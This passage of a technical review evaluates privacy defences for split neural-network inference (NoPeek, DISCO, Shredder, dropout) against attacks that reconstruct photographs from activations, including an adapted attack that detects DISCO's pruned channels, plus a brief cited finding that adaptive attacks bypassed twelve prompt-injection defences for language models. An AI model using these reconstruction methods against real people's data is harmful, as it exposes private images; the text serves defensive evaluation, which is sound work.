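Li and colleagues chose three settings for each defence according to how well the inverse network did against it, because they found that attack more stable than the searches. They did not tune the defences to equal accuracy, so accuracies range from 77.35 to 79.97 per cent and some of the curves don't overlap. NoPeek at its strongest setting was more accurate than dropout at its weakest (78.56 against 78.09 per cent), and it leaked less than any dropout setting under all five attacks. These two defences can therefore be compared without a shared accuracy.

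Choosing settings with one attack can also hide what they do to others. As the NoPeek penalty increased, accuracy fell from 79.97 to 79.23 and then 78.56 per cent. The inverse network's SSIM hardly moved:

| NoPeek accuracy (%) | Inverse network | GLASS | GLASS++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.97 | 0.376 | 0.554 | 0.678 |
| 79.23 | 0.377 | 0.422 | 0.549 |
| 78.56 | 0.352 | 0.343 | 0.532 |

The first increase in strength reduced accuracy, and a test using only the inverse network would have shown no added protection. The increase did lower SSIM by 0.132 under GLASS.

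Li and colleagues trained 50 noise distributions for Shredder with the same weight on noise and picked three at random, so its three settings do not really represent different strengths of defence. Accuracy varied by 1.5 points between them, but the GLASS++ scores were 0.695, 0.695 and 0.697. The least accurate setting therefore lost accuracy without a meaningful gain in privacy, and the three points do not show a trade-off between the two.

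Accuracy is also a poor guide to DISCO's strength on this task. Between its weakest and middle settings, accuracy fell by only 0.08 points, from 79.34 to 79.26 per cent, while the SSIM fell from 0.620 to 0.220 under likelihood maximisation and from 0.784 to 0.584 under GLASS++. NoPeek's middle setting, at 79.23 per cent, is close to both in accuracy. It protects much better than DISCO's weakest setting under every attack, but is nearly level with the middle setting under several. The 0.08-point difference is too small to decide which comparison is fair. With 10,000 test images, for example, the standard error of an accuracy near 79 per cent would be about 0.4 points.

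The leakage scores are uncertain too. Stronger adversarial learning should make reconstruction harder, but the SSIM under GLASS rose from 0.626 at the middle setting to 0.686 at the strongest. Part of this rise may be chance, since a search can end at a good or bad solution and there were only 40 images.

The attacks were also not completely fixed. Li and colleagues adjusted some of their settings for particular defences, and against NoPeek they dropped the smoothness penalty so that the search tried only to match the activation. They probably did this because NoPeek makes the activations of different images very similar. In one test, the distance that GLASS minimised was about a hundred times smaller on the NoPeek model than on the original one, so a smoothness penalty with its usual weight could outweigh the match with the activation. But dropping the penalty leaves rMLE with no image prior,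 which may account for part of its SSIM of 0.006. Keeping the same settings for every defence can therefore change the balance of an attack, but adjusting them also changes the attack somewhat. The best remedy is probably to tune each attack's settings for every defence with equal effort, and to report them.

### DISCO and NoPeek at similar accuracy

Li and colleagues concluded that NoPeek and DISCO were the most effective of the seven defences, so Lei and colleagues later tested DRAG against these two. The table compares their middle settings, where accuracy is 79.23 per cent for NoPeek and 79.26 per cent for DISCO. A lower SSIM and a higher LPIPS indicate better protection.

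| Attack | SSIM, NoPeek | SSIM, DISCO | LPIPS, NoPeek | LPIPS, DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rMLE | 0.006 | 0.147 | 0.855 | 0.784 |
| Likelihood maximisation | 0.171 | 0.220 | 0.729 | 0.762 |
| Inverse network | 0.377 | 0.336 | 0.607 | 0.626 |
| GLASS | 0.422 | 0.464 | 0.351 | 0.328 |
| GLASS++ | 0.549 | 0.584 | 0.295 | 0.241 |

By SSIM, NoPeek protects better than DISCO against four attacks but worse against the inverse network. By LPIPS, DISCO also protects better against likelihood maximisation. However, the inverse network's PSNR is slightly lower against NoPeek (15.51 decibels) than against DISCO (15.84), which indicates better protection from NoPeek.

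For every attack except rMLE, the SSIM gap between the defences is between 0.035 and 0.049. In DISCO's original tests on CelebA, SSIM had a spread of about 0.09 across images. If the spread was similar here, the standard error would be about 0.014 for an average over 40 images and about 0.02 for the difference between two such averages. The gaps are therefore around two standard errors. Using the same 40 faces for both defences should make the comparison more precise, but Li and colleagues report only the averages. The results lean towards NoPeek but don't establish a clear winner.

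Qiu and colleagues found a much larger difference. They also attacked a ResNet-18 trained on the same CelebA attractiveness task, and tested three defences against GLASS and their own attack.

| Defence | SSIM, GLASS | SSIM, Qiu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.945 |
| NoPeek | 0.701 | 0.785 |
| DISCO | 0.879 | 0.922 |
| Siamese | 0.889 | 0.929 |

DISCO lowered GLASS's SSIM by 0.006, while NoPeek lowered it by 0.184. Qiu and colleagues concluded that DISCO and the Siamese defence are weak against current attacks and that NoPeek still works to some extent. NoPeek also outperformed DISCO under GLASS in Li and colleagues' comparison, but the gap there was 0.042, compared with 0.178 here.

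The split point explains part of the difference. Qiu and colleagues tested the defences at the shallowest of their three split points. Their undefended scores at the next split point nearly match those that Li and colleagues obtained after the third block (0.801 and 0.808 for GLASS, for example), so the defence tests probably used a split about one block shallower than the third. The channels that DISCO leaves at that depth may be enough to rebuild the face.

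DISCO's strength may also have differed between the two studies. Both set the weight of NoPeek's penalty to 5, and both list a trade-off weight of 0.95 and a pruning ratio of 0.1 for DISCO. But Li and colleagues attribute DISCO's protection to removing 95 per cent of the channels, which fits their settings only if the two labels are swapped. If Qiu and colleagues followed the labels literally, their DISCO removed only 10 per cent of the channels, which would help explain why it had almost no effect.

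The GLASS paper reports only one setting per defence and doesn't give the accuracy of the defended models, so NoPeek may have reduced accuracy more than DISCO did. The results are therefore good evidence that DISCO fails against GLASS at the tested setting, but much weaker evidence about which defence is better at equal accuracy.

### Another network and other scores

*What Your Features Reveal* compares two defences, DISCO and NoPeek combined with Laplace noise, on ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 split after an early layer. The table shows the PSNR of the reconstructions and how often a separate classifier assigned them to the original image's correct class. Lower values mean better protection on both measures.

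| Attack | PSNR, NoPeek and noise | PSNR, DISCO | Correct class, NoPeek and noise (%) | Correct class, DISCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 21.87 | 27.10 | 26.9 | 35.9 |
| Self-guided deep image prior | 21.69 | 26.02 | 53.3 | 43.7 |
| FIA-Align | 26.05 | 26.49 | 38.3 | 37.4 |
| FIA-Flow | 27.70 | 26.75 | 62.2 | 59.0 |

The first two attacks search through the weights of an image-generating network, much as likelihood maximisation does. FIA-Align is trained on pairs of images and activations. *What Your Features Reveal* introduces FIA-Flow, which refines its output with a pre-trained image generator. A fifth attack, an early search method, failed against both defences.

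Measured by PSNR, NoPeek with noise protects far better under the two searches, slightly better under FIA-Align and worse under FIA-Flow. Noise may explain much of that pattern, since it badly disturbed the searches in Li and colleagues' tests, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from NoPeek's.

The choice of score matters as much as the choice of attack. Under the self-guided search, NoPeek with noise did better than DISCO on PSNR by more than 4 decibels, but the classifier recognised 53.3 per cent of its reconstructions and 43.7 per cent of those from DISCO. DISCO was better at hiding what a picture shows under three of the four attacks. Again, no accuracies are given for the defended models, so the two defences may have been at very different points on their trade-off curves.

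### Easy tasks and harder ones

Li and colleagues explain that they could remove 95 per cent of the channels because the task is so simple that many of them are redundant. DISCO lost less than one point of accuracy in all three of its settings, so its trade-off curve looks excellent.

Pruning reduced accuracy more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When Perera and colleagues applied DISCO to ConvNeXt with a pruning ratio of 0.4, accuracy fell from 86.4 to 84.4 per cent. They trained their attacks on the defended activations. The LPIPS of their own attack's reconstructions rose from 0.171 without DISCO to 0.227 with it, a modest loss of quality. The harder task is only one possible reason for the larger drop in accuracy, because the network and split point also differ from those in the GLASS study. Still, a developer with a demanding task shouldn't expect the trade-off that DISCO achieved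 on attractiveness.

Perera and colleagues also compressed ConvNeXt's activations heavily with JPEG, without any intention of protecting privacy.

| Change to the activation | Change in accuracy (points) | LPIPS, FIA-Align | LPIPS, FIA-Flow | LPIPS, Perera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO, pruning ratio 0.4 | −2.0 | 0.509 | 0.260 | 0.227 |
| JPEG, quality 3 | −0.8 | 0.645 | 0.364 | 0.353 |

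Compression degraded these reconstructions more than DISCO did and reduced accuracy less. It also degraded reconstructions more under a fourth attack, which uses a pre-trained diffusion model. Of the two remaining attacks, one gave almost equal scores for the two defences and the other favoured DISCO, but both attacks produced very poor images against either defence, with an LPIPS above 0.73. Each defence was tested at only one setting, and DISCO might do better with a different pruning ratio. Many split systems would compress their activations anyway to save bandwidth, so an evaluator should include ordinary compression in the comparison and measure how much protection a defence adds to it.

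## Adapting the attack to DISCO's pruning

DISCO sets the channels it removes to zero, which misleads a search attack because the true photograph would have produced different values there. Lei and colleagues made a small change to their diffusion attack, DRAG, to correct for this, and DISCO's large lead over NoPeek disappeared.

### Why the true photograph loses

Suppose an activation has four channels with one number each. The true photograph gives (3, 1.5, 2, 2.5). DISCO removes the second and fourth channels, so the device sends (3, 0, 2, 0). The attacker compares two candidates with the activation the device sent.

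| Candidate | Its channels | Squared distance, all channels | Squared distance, surviving channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True photograph | (3, 1.5, 2, 2.5) | 2.25 + 6.25 = 8.5 | 0 |
| Wrong image | (2.5, 0.2, 1.5, 0.1) | 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.55 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

When the attacker compares all four channels, the wrong image matches much better than the true photograph, but the true photograph matches perfectly when the attacker compares only the first and third.

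The same thing happens with any number of channels. For a candidate x, the squared distance splits into two sums:

‖f_c(x) − h‖² = Σ over kept channels (f_c(x)ᵢ − ĥᵢ)² + Σ over removed channels f_c(x)ᵢ²

The first sum compares the candidate with real values from the photograph. The second penalises any image that produces a response in the removed channels, which the true photograph usually does. More computing time doesn't fix this, because reducing the total further may move the candidate further from the photograph.

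On vision transformers, DRAG uses cosine distance for each image patch instead of squared distance, but the zeros mislead it in the same way. If q is the removed channels' share of a patch's total squared magnitude, the true photograph's distance from the pruned activation is

1 − √(1 − q)

In the example, q is 8.5/21.5, or about 0.40. The true photograph has a distance of 0.22, and the wrong image has a distance of 0.004. If the removed channels are of average size, q roughly equals the pruning ratio, so the true photograph's distance would be about 0.05 with a tenth of the channels removed and 0.29 with half removed. Any image with a lower distance would rank ahead of the true photograph.

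### Finding the removed channels

The attacker in Lei and colleagues' test doesn't have DISCO's mask, but can estimate it from the activation itself, because the removed channels generally have smaller values than the others. For an activation h∗ with N patches, the adapted attack works like this:

1. Calculate each channel's average magnitude over the patches, mᵢ = (1/N) Σ |h∗ₙᵢ|.
2. Discard the channels with a low mᵢ.
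3. Run the search as before, but calculate the distance between the candidate's activation and h∗ from the remaining channels only.

Lei and colleagues applied this magnitude filter to the older search attacks as well as to DRAG. The filter requires no training, no extra images and no queries to the device. The attacker needs to know or suspect that something is removing channels, but a large group of nearly empty channels in every activation would be a strong hint.

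The attacker also has to choose a cutoff below which a channel counts as removed. Keeping a removed channel is a worse mistake than dropping a genuine one. Suppose the attacker in the example correctly drops the fourth channel but keeps the second. The true photograph's squared distance is then 2.25 and the wrong image's is 0.54, so the attacker still picks the wrong image. If the attacker instead drops both removed channels and also the third, which was genuine, the true photograph's distance is 0 and the wrong image's is 0.25, so the attacker picks the true photograph. When unsure about a channel, the attacker should drop it, because losing some genuine information does less harm than trying to match a false target.

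Many convolutional networks set negative values to zero, so a channel can be zero across a whole image without being pruned. The filter would discard such a channel too, which is again the less harmful mistake.

### The experiment

Lei and colleagues presented the test at ICML in 2025. They reused the thirty photographs from their tests of undefended models and split two pre-trained encoders, CLIP-ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-Base, after layer 12. The older search attacks had already done badly at this depth without any defence.

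Neither encoder came with a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Lei and colleagues therefore trained a new classification layer with the encoder frozen, then fine-tuned the whole model with DISCO or NoPeek. Starting the defence with an untrained layer would have reduced accuracy considerably. They used half of ImageNet's training images for this training and reserved the other half for the attacker.

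Each defence had three settings. DISCO removed 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the channels, and NoPeek's penalty had a weight of 1, 3 or 5. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

| Defence | Setting | CLIP-ViT-B/16 (%) | DINOv2-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.87 | 83.81 |
| DISCO | weakest | 79.20 | 83.51 |
| DISCO | middle | 79.02 | 83.46 |
| DISCO | strongest | 78.04 | 82.85 |
| NoPeek | weakest | 79.28 | 83.43 |
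| NoPeek | middle | 78.67 | 83.39 |
| NoPeek | strongest | 77.88 | 83.22 |

At the strongest settings on CLIP, the defences differ in accuracy by 0.16 points. If Lei and colleagues measured accuracy on all 50,000 validation images, each figure has a standard error of about 0.19 points, so the two are practically equal. Their accuracies are much closer than in most of the earlier comparisons, and the task is much harder than judging whether a face is attractive.

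Lei and colleagues also give the defences an advantage by assuming an informed defender, who knows how DRAG works and can prepare for it. Many evaluations of attacks instead use a defence exactly as its inventors left it. For NoPeek, they calculated the distance correlation with the same cosine distance that DRAG uses for matching, so training weakened the relationship the attack depends on. For DISCO, they simulated the attacker with an inverse network that had the same architecture as the one in DRAG++.

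The informed defender did not prepare for the magnitude filter, though. DISCO's training does not reward the pruning network for disguising which channels it removed, since a simulated inverse network can learn to ignore those channels anyway.

### Results on CLIP

The table shows DRAG's results at the strongest settings. Lower MS-SSIM, higher LPIPS and lower DINO similarity indicate better protection.

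| Defence | Attack | MS-SSIM | LPIPS | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DRAG | 0.674 | 0.186 | 0.933 |
| DISCO | DRAG, unchanged | 0.079 | 0.745 | 0.320 |
| DISCO | DRAG with the filter | 0.456 | 0.378 | 0.756 |
| NoPeek | DRAG, unchanged | 0.447 | 0.384 | 0.810 |

Without the filter, DRAG's reconstructions against DISCO had almost nothing of the original layout, whereas those against NoPeek kept most of what DRAG recovered from an undefended model. An evaluator who ran only this fixed attack would have chosen DISCO. Adding the filter raised MS-SSIM against DISCO by 0.377. With the filter, NoPeek protects better on MS-SSIM and LPIPS, and DISCO on DINO similarity.

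The reversal at this setting is narrow. NoPeek leads by 0.009 on MS-SSIM and 0.006 on LPIPS, while DISCO leads by 0.054 on DINO similarity. If scores varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages over thirty photographs would have a standard error of about 0.04. None of the three gaps is large compared with that, so the two defences are roughly tied. The increase of 0.377 is about ten standard errors, so chance can't explain the loss of DISCO's lead.

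The weaker settings give NoPeek more of an advantage. This table shows DRAG's MS-SSIM at all three.

| Setting | DISCO, unchanged attack | DISCO, filter | NoPeek, unchanged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.331 | 0.593 | 0.553 |
| Middle | 0.270 | 0.608 | 0.489 |
| Strongest | 0.079 | 0.456 | 0.447 |

Under the unchanged attack, DISCO did better than NoPeek in all nine comparisons (three settings, each with three scores). With the filter, NoPeek did better in seven, including all six on MS-SSIM and LPIPS. The results at the middle settings need some caution because NoPeek was 0.35 points less accurate there. At the weakest settings, NoPeek was slightly more accurate and still did better on MS-SSIM and LPIPS, while DINO similarity was almost equal (0.877 for DISCO and 0.878 for NoPeek).

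The unchanged attack also overstated the benefit of removing more channels. Going from DISCO's weakest setting to its strongest reduced accuracy by 1.16 points. It lowered MS-SSIM by 0.252 under the unchanged attack, but by 0.137 under the adapted one.

DISCO at its strongest setting still partly protects the image, since adapted DRAG scored 0.456 on MS-SSIM against it, compared with 0.674 with no defence. But this setting prunes only half the channels, which leaves the server with a lot of data. CLIP-ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches and gives each one 768 channels, for a total of 150,528 numbers, as many as the image has pixel values. Pruning leaves 75,264 of them unchanged, and those still cover every patch.

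### Weaker attacks gain less

Lei and colleagues gave the filter to the older search attacks too. The table shows DINO similarity on CLIP, again at the strongest settings.

| Attack | No defence | DISCO, unchanged attack | DISCO, filter | NoPeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rMLE | 0.652 | 0.113 | 0.207 | 0.375 |
| Likelihood maximisation | 0.425 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| GLASS | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.486 | 0.314 |
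| DRAG | 0.933 | 0.320 | 0.756 | 0.810 |

The filter raised DRAG's similarity by 0.436, but the other attacks gained less than 0.1 each. Likelihood maximisation, the attack used in the original DISCO tests, barely improved. An evaluator who adapted only that attack would have concluded that DISCO withstood an adaptive attack.

The filter corrects the target, but the attack still has to find an image that matches it. With half of the channels pruned, more images match those that remain, and the attack relies on its image prior to choose among them. DRAG has a strong prior, while rMLE uses total variation, a smoothness rule that helps little.

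rMLE's results at the weakest setting support this explanation. With only a tenth of the channels removed, the filter raised its DINO similarity from 0.177 to 0.688 and its MS-SSIM from 0.196 to 0.406. Both adapted scores are slightly above those for the undefended encoder, 0.652 and 0.388. A weak attack could therefore benefit greatly from the filter as long as enough channels remained. Likelihood maximisation didn't improve much at any setting, but on this encoder it had mostly failed at layer 12 even with no defence.

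Before the adaptation, DRAG's strong prior gave it no advantage. Against DISCO's strongest setting, DRAG had the lowest MS-SSIM of the four attacks and a lower DINO similarity than GLASS. A powerful attack with the wrong target can produce a convincing image of something else. Testing defences only with the attack that performed best on undefended models would have been a poor strategy here.

### Results on DINOv2

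On DINOv2 the filter all but cancelled DISCO's protection.

| Defence | Attack | MS-SSIM | LPIPS | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DRAG | 0.758 | 0.144 | 0.946 |
| DISCO | DRAG, unchanged | 0.570 | 0.288 | 0.843 |
| DISCO | DRAG with the filter | 0.755 | 0.147 | 0.942 |
| NoPeek | DRAG, unchanged | 0.501 | 0.298 | 0.909 |

DISCO removed half the channels and lowered accuracy by almost a point, yet the adapted DRAG attack reconstructed the photographs about as well as it did from the undefended encoder. The remaining channels apparently contained nearly everything DRAG could use.

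Adapting the attack reversed the ranking only on DINO similarity, where NoPeek now leads by a small margin, 0.032. The larger change was on MS-SSIM and LPIPS, where NoPeek already had better scores. Its advantage grew from 0.069 to 0.254 on MS-SSIM and from 0.010 to 0.151 on LPIPS. NoPeek was also 0.37 points more accurate at these settings, so the comparison doesn't depend on matching the two defences' accuracy.

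With the filter, NoPeek's strongest setting beats DISCO's in all twelve comparisons (four attacks, each measured on three scores). Without it, NoPeek wins only six. The weaker attacks also improved far more than they did on CLIP. For example, likelihood maximisation's DINO similarity rose from 0.478 to 0.790. The older attacks were already more effective on this encoder, which may be why a correct target helped them more.

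Some of the DINOv2 figures for the unchanged attacks look wrong. DISCO's weakest and middle settings have identical results for all four attacks and all three scores, to four decimal places, even though the models differ in accuracy. Lei and colleagues may have copied one set of results over the other or attacked the same model twice. Those rows are too doubtful to support any conclusion. The duplication doesn't affect the rows for the strongest setting or any of the results with the filter.

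The undefended rows are also an imperfect baseline, because they come from the original pre-trained encoders, whereas Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the defended ones on ImageNet. At DISCO's weakest setting on DINOv2, adapted DRAG reached an MS-SSIM of 0.792, higher than the 0.758 it reached with no defence. Pruning can't add information about the photograph, so fine-tuning, chance or some side effect of the filter must explain the difference. Testing an encoder fine-tuned without a defence would have separated these explanations.

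### How far the results favour NoPeek

DISCO's score fell because the attacker adapted the attack to DISCO's pruning. Lei and colleagues did not adapt it to NoPeek, although they noticed that the distance DRAG minimises was much smaller on NoPeek models than on undefended ones. An attacker might, for instance, first subtract the average activation of many public images, so that the small differences between photographs count for more. If such a change raised NoPeek's scores, the ranking could change again.

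DISCO's own results before and after the filter are enough to show that its original lead came mostly from a mismatch between the attack and the defence. The evidence that NoPeek protects better is weaker, because it compares an attack adapted to DISCO with one that was not adapted to NoPeek. That conclusion is provisional even on DINOv2, where the gap is wide.

NoPeek may also have been at a disadvantage because Lei and colleagues added its penalty only during fine-tuning, whereas its inventors trained networks with it from the start. A pre-trained encoder has already learned to keep plenty of detail, and fairly short fine-tuning may not remove as much of it as full training would. Training CLIP or DINOv2 from scratch with NoPeek would be extremely expensive, so the fine-tuned version is probably closer to what a developer would use.

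DISCO may also have been at a disadvantage. Lei and colleagues describe it as a pruning module and don't mention the spatial decoupler, which Singh and colleagues added so that an attacker couldn't recover the full image from the remaining channels. The DINOv2 results look very much like the recovery that the decoupler was meant to prevent. However, a developer can't simply put the decoupler in front of a pre-trained transformer, which expects an ordinary image. The experiment is strong evidence against pruning a pre-trained encoder, but weaker evidence against a network trained with all of DISCO's parts.

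All four attacks in the defended tests were searches by an attacker who had the client model's parameters. Fine-tuning changes an encoder's parameters, so an attacker could no longer get them by downloading the public version. The company that trained and split the model would still have them, but an outsider might not.

Testing inverse networks trained on the defended activations would also have been useful, because a trained decoder had already beaten a search attack against DISCO in the supplement by Singh and colleagues. The magnitude filter lets a search attack ignore removed channels much as a trained decoder can, but without any training.

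The split point probably also affects how badly the zeros mislead a search. At a shallow split of a ResNet-18, Qiu and colleagues' attack reached 31.2 decibels against DISCO without a filter, compared with 33.1 on the undefended model. At layer 12 of CLIP, the same stated pruning ratio, 0.1, cut the MS-SSIM of unmodified DRAG from 0.674 to 0.331.

### How DISCO might respond

The device could counter this attack by filling the removed channels with plausible values instead of zeros, so that the attacker could no longer find them by their magnitude. In the four-channel example, it might send (3, 2.6, 2, 1.2) instead of (3, 0, 2, 0). The true photograph's squared distance from this is 1.21 + 1.69 = 2.9, while a wrong image giving (2.5, 2.4, 1.5, 1) has a squared distance of only 0.58. If the attacker drops the smallest channel, the distances become 1.21 and 0.54, so the wrong image is still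 closer.

None of the experiments discussed here tests this version of DISCO, so its effect on privacy and accuracy is unknown. The choice of filling would matter a great deal:

- A fixed value for each channel, such as its average over many photographs, would be easy to recognise once the attacker had seen a few activations.
- Random values would vary, but they might not have the smooth spatial pattern of a real channel.
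- Values from another photograph would look natural within each channel, yet they might disagree with the channels that DISCO kept.

The redundancy that Singh and colleagues found would help the attacker. If many channels hold similar information, an attacker can predict each one from the others and discard those that don't fit. The attacker could also ignore the mask and, for each candidate, leave out whichever half of the channels matches worst. In the filled example, the true photograph then has a distance of 0 and the wrong image 0.08, so the true photograph is again the closer match. A real search would be harder because the set of ignored channels would change with the candidate.

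Filling the pruned channels with plausible false values could also make the server model less accurate. The model can learn to work with zeros because they always mean the same thing, but it could mistake false values for real activations. DISCO trains the server model alongside the pruning network, so a developer could include the filling in that training. The server model might then learn which channels are unreliable, and an attacker who holds its parameters could try to extract that information from them. An attacker with enough pairs of photographs and filled activations could also train an inverse network to reconstruct photographs despite the filling.

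Another option is to prune more channels. On DINOv2, the defender would have to prune well over half of them, since pruning half barely affected adapted DRAG. Accuracy would presumably fall further, but no one has measured by how much at a pruning ratio that stops this attack.

A developer could instead train the pruning network against a search that uses the filter. This is hard to do directly because DRAG takes about half an hour to reconstruct one photograph, and training would need thousands of photographs reconstructed repeatedly. If the developer used a faster simulated attacker, they would again face the problem that defeating one attacker doesn't imply defeating another.

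Adding noise to the surviving channels would still give some protection against an attacker who had found the mask. In the DISCO paper, Singh and colleagues tested Gaussian noise alone, increasing it until it prevented reconstruction. This took a standard deviation of 400, which left the classifier close to guessing. Deng and colleagues argue that defences waste much of their noise on information the task doesn't need, and that removing this information first should reduce the amount of noise required. A version of DISCO based on this idea would use pruning to reduce the information that the noise has to hide, and would rely on the noise for protection.

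The device must choose its defence before it sends anything, but the attacker can store the activations and try new methods later. A filled or noisy version of DISCO would therefore need its own adaptive tests before release. *SIMBA*, a later benchmark by Singh and colleagues, builds different attacks around what the attacker knows. A test of DISCO could do the same, running each search for an attacker who doesn't know about the pruning, one who knows the rule, and one who has the mask itself. The last would show how much of DISCO's measured protection depends on the attacker failing to find the mask.

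## Adapting attacks to other defences

The magnitude filter works against DISCO because the pruned channels are visibly empty. Other defences leave different traces, so an evaluator has to adapt the attack to each one. Most of the rules for adapting attacks come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

### A procedure for adaptive tests

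In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, although nearly all of the original papers had included tests with adaptive attacks. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, and a common mistake was to reuse, unchanged, an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences that protect language models against malicious instructions, most of them with success rates above 90 per cent. Most of these defences had shown rates near zero in their original tests. Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. By that standard, needing half an hour per photograph does not justify leaving DRAG out of a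 test. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), fixed attacks are still useful as a baseline but often miss what an attacker who knows the defence could do.

For split inference, an adaptive test could go like this:

1. State what the defence is meant to hide, and from which attacker.
2. List what the server can still see or infer, such as which values are zero, whether the noise repeats, and how the device chose what to send.
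3. Change the attack to use this. For a search attack, change the distance it minimises. For an inverse network, change the training data.
4. Run the attack with the defence off. If it fails there too, its failure against the defence is no evidence of protection.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with a simple attack because its failures are easier to understand. They also recommend a consistent objective, meaning that a better score always corresponds to a more successful attack. Without a consistent objective, even a perfect search can fail, as happens when an attacker uses an ordinary search to match DISCO's zeros.

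An evaluator can check for this problem because, unlike a real attacker, they have the true photograph. They can use the attack's objective to compute the distance for both the photograph and the finished reconstruction, then compare the two.

| Distance of the true photograph | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly larger than the reconstruction's | The objective favours wrong images | A different objective |
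| Clearly smaller | The search got stuck | Other starting points, step sizes or optimisers |
| About the same, but the images differ | The objective can't tell them apart | A more sensitive distance or a stronger image prior |

Only the last row is compatible with a defence that has really removed the information, and even there a better distance measure might separate the two images.

Ordinary settings such as the learning rate can matter as much as the attack's objective. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, studied attacks that reconstruct faces from a trained classifier instead of from activations. They replaced the attack's loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold, then used a separate classifier to measure how many reconstructions showed the right person. On the face dataset FaceScrub, the success rate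 rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. The largest increase, from 10.5 to 69.2 per cent, was for NegLS, a defence that suppresses the gradients the attack follows.

The success rate on the undefended model also rose, from 82.3 to 96.9 per cent, so the standard attack had passed the check in step 4 without being well tuned. Judging the same images with a different classifier also raised the measured success rate for one model, from 43.0 to 90.1 per cent.

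Even when a well-tuned attack fails, its failure does not establish an upper limit on leakage. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, call this result "non-detection". They call a result "undetermined" if the attack has not passed its control tests.

### Random masks and noise

Like DISCO, dropout leaves its mask visible in the zeros, so the attacker can compare only the surviving values:

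d(x) = Σ mᵢ (f_c(x)ᵢ − hᵢ)² / Σ mᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 for a value the device kept and 0 for one it removed. The true photograph has a distance of 0 no matter how many values the device removed.

Li and colleagues attribute dropout's weakness against search attacks to this visible mask, and say that dropout must remove about 90 per cent of the values to give enough protection. At their strongest dropout setting, GLASS++ reached an SSIM of 0.766, compared with 0.833 on the undefended model.

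Independent random noise leaves no mask to find. Against random defences, Tramèr and colleagues describe averaging the attack's gradient over many random draws. This doesn't help a search that uses squared distance against simple additive noise. If the noise n has an average of zero, then

E‖f_c(x) + n − h‖² = ‖f_c(x) − h‖² + E‖n‖²

The last term doesn't depend on the candidate x, so the averaging leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. A more useful change is to choose a distance that suits the noise. For Laplace noise of scale b, the probability of receiving h if the image was x satisfies

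−log p(h | x) = Σ |hᵢ − f_c(x)ᵢ| / b + constant

If the defence adds Laplace noise, the attacker should minimise the sum of absolute differences between the observed activations and those of the reconstructed image. rMLE uses squared differences, which suit Gaussian noise but give too much weight to the occasional large values that Laplace noise produces. Even with absolute differences, the noise hides some detail, and the attacker needs a good image prior to fill it in.

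Shredder's noise is less random because the device picks one of several stored noise distributions, each with its own saved order of values. Li and colleagues plotted the noisy activations using t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. With 50 noise distributions, the activations fell into 50 distinct clusters, so an attacker can tell which distribution the device used for an activation and ignore the other 49. Li and colleagues report that this greatly improves the attack.

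An attacker with the client model's parameters might not even need the stored distributions. They could estimate the typical noise in cluster j as

n̂ⱼ = (average activation in cluster j) − (average of f_c(x) over public images)

and subtract it before starting the search. This assumes that the private and public images are similar on average. More distributions would slow the attacker down, since each cluster would fill more slowly, but the clusters would remain as long as each distribution kept its own order.

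### NoPeek's small distances

NoPeek makes the activations of different images more alike, which shrinks the distance that an attacker's search minimises. In the GLASS test by Li and colleagues, this distance was about a hundred times smaller than normal.

A wrong image can produce an activation that is only a small distance from the target's. Suppose two photographs give the activations (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1). Their cosine distance, which DRAG uses for vision transformers, is only 0.0002. If the attacker first subtracts the average activation, (10, 0), the two become (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), and the distance is 2, the largest possible. The second component distinguishes the photographs, but it barely affected the original distance.

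With real activations, the attacker could measure each difference relative to how much that value normally varies:

d(x) = Σ (f_c(x)ᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of value i over many public images. This would give more weight to the small differences that NoPeek leaves. It would also restore the balance between the distance and the image prior, which matters for attacks such as rMLE that add the two together. DRAG already scales each correction to a fixed length, so an equal shrinking of all differences should hardly affect it. Uneven shrinking, as in the example, could still mislead it.

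Li and colleagues believe that NoPeek, adversarial learning and the Siamese defence only make matching harder, and that a strong enough search can overcome them. Their results partly support this, since GLASS++ recovered far more from NoPeek's activations than rMLE did. But GLASS++ still did worse against NoPeek than against the undefended model. Either NoPeek removed some information or the search didn't find all of it, and these tests can't show which.

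If the device rounds its activations or adds noise, it may also erase the small differences permanently, and dividing by σᵢ would then amplify the errors. An evaluator should attack the activations exactly as the device would send them, including any rounding.

### Retraining the inverse network

An attacker can adapt an inverse network by training it on defended activations, without changing the objective. If the defence is random, the attacker records several activations for each image.

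Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, presented a stronger version of this attack at NeurIPS in 2022. In their method, sensitive feature distillation, the attacker first tries to turn the defended activation back into an ordinary one:

1. The attacker trains a shadow model, an undefended network for the same task, on their own images and splits it at the same layer.
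2. They put each image through both client models. This gives a defended activation h from the real one and a clean activation h_s from the shadow model.
3. A network called the feature distiller, D, learns to predict the clean activation by minimising Σ‖D(h) − h_s‖².
4. An inverse network g learns to reconstruct the image from the distiller's output by minimising Σ‖g(D(h)) − x‖². The attacker trains D and g in alternation.

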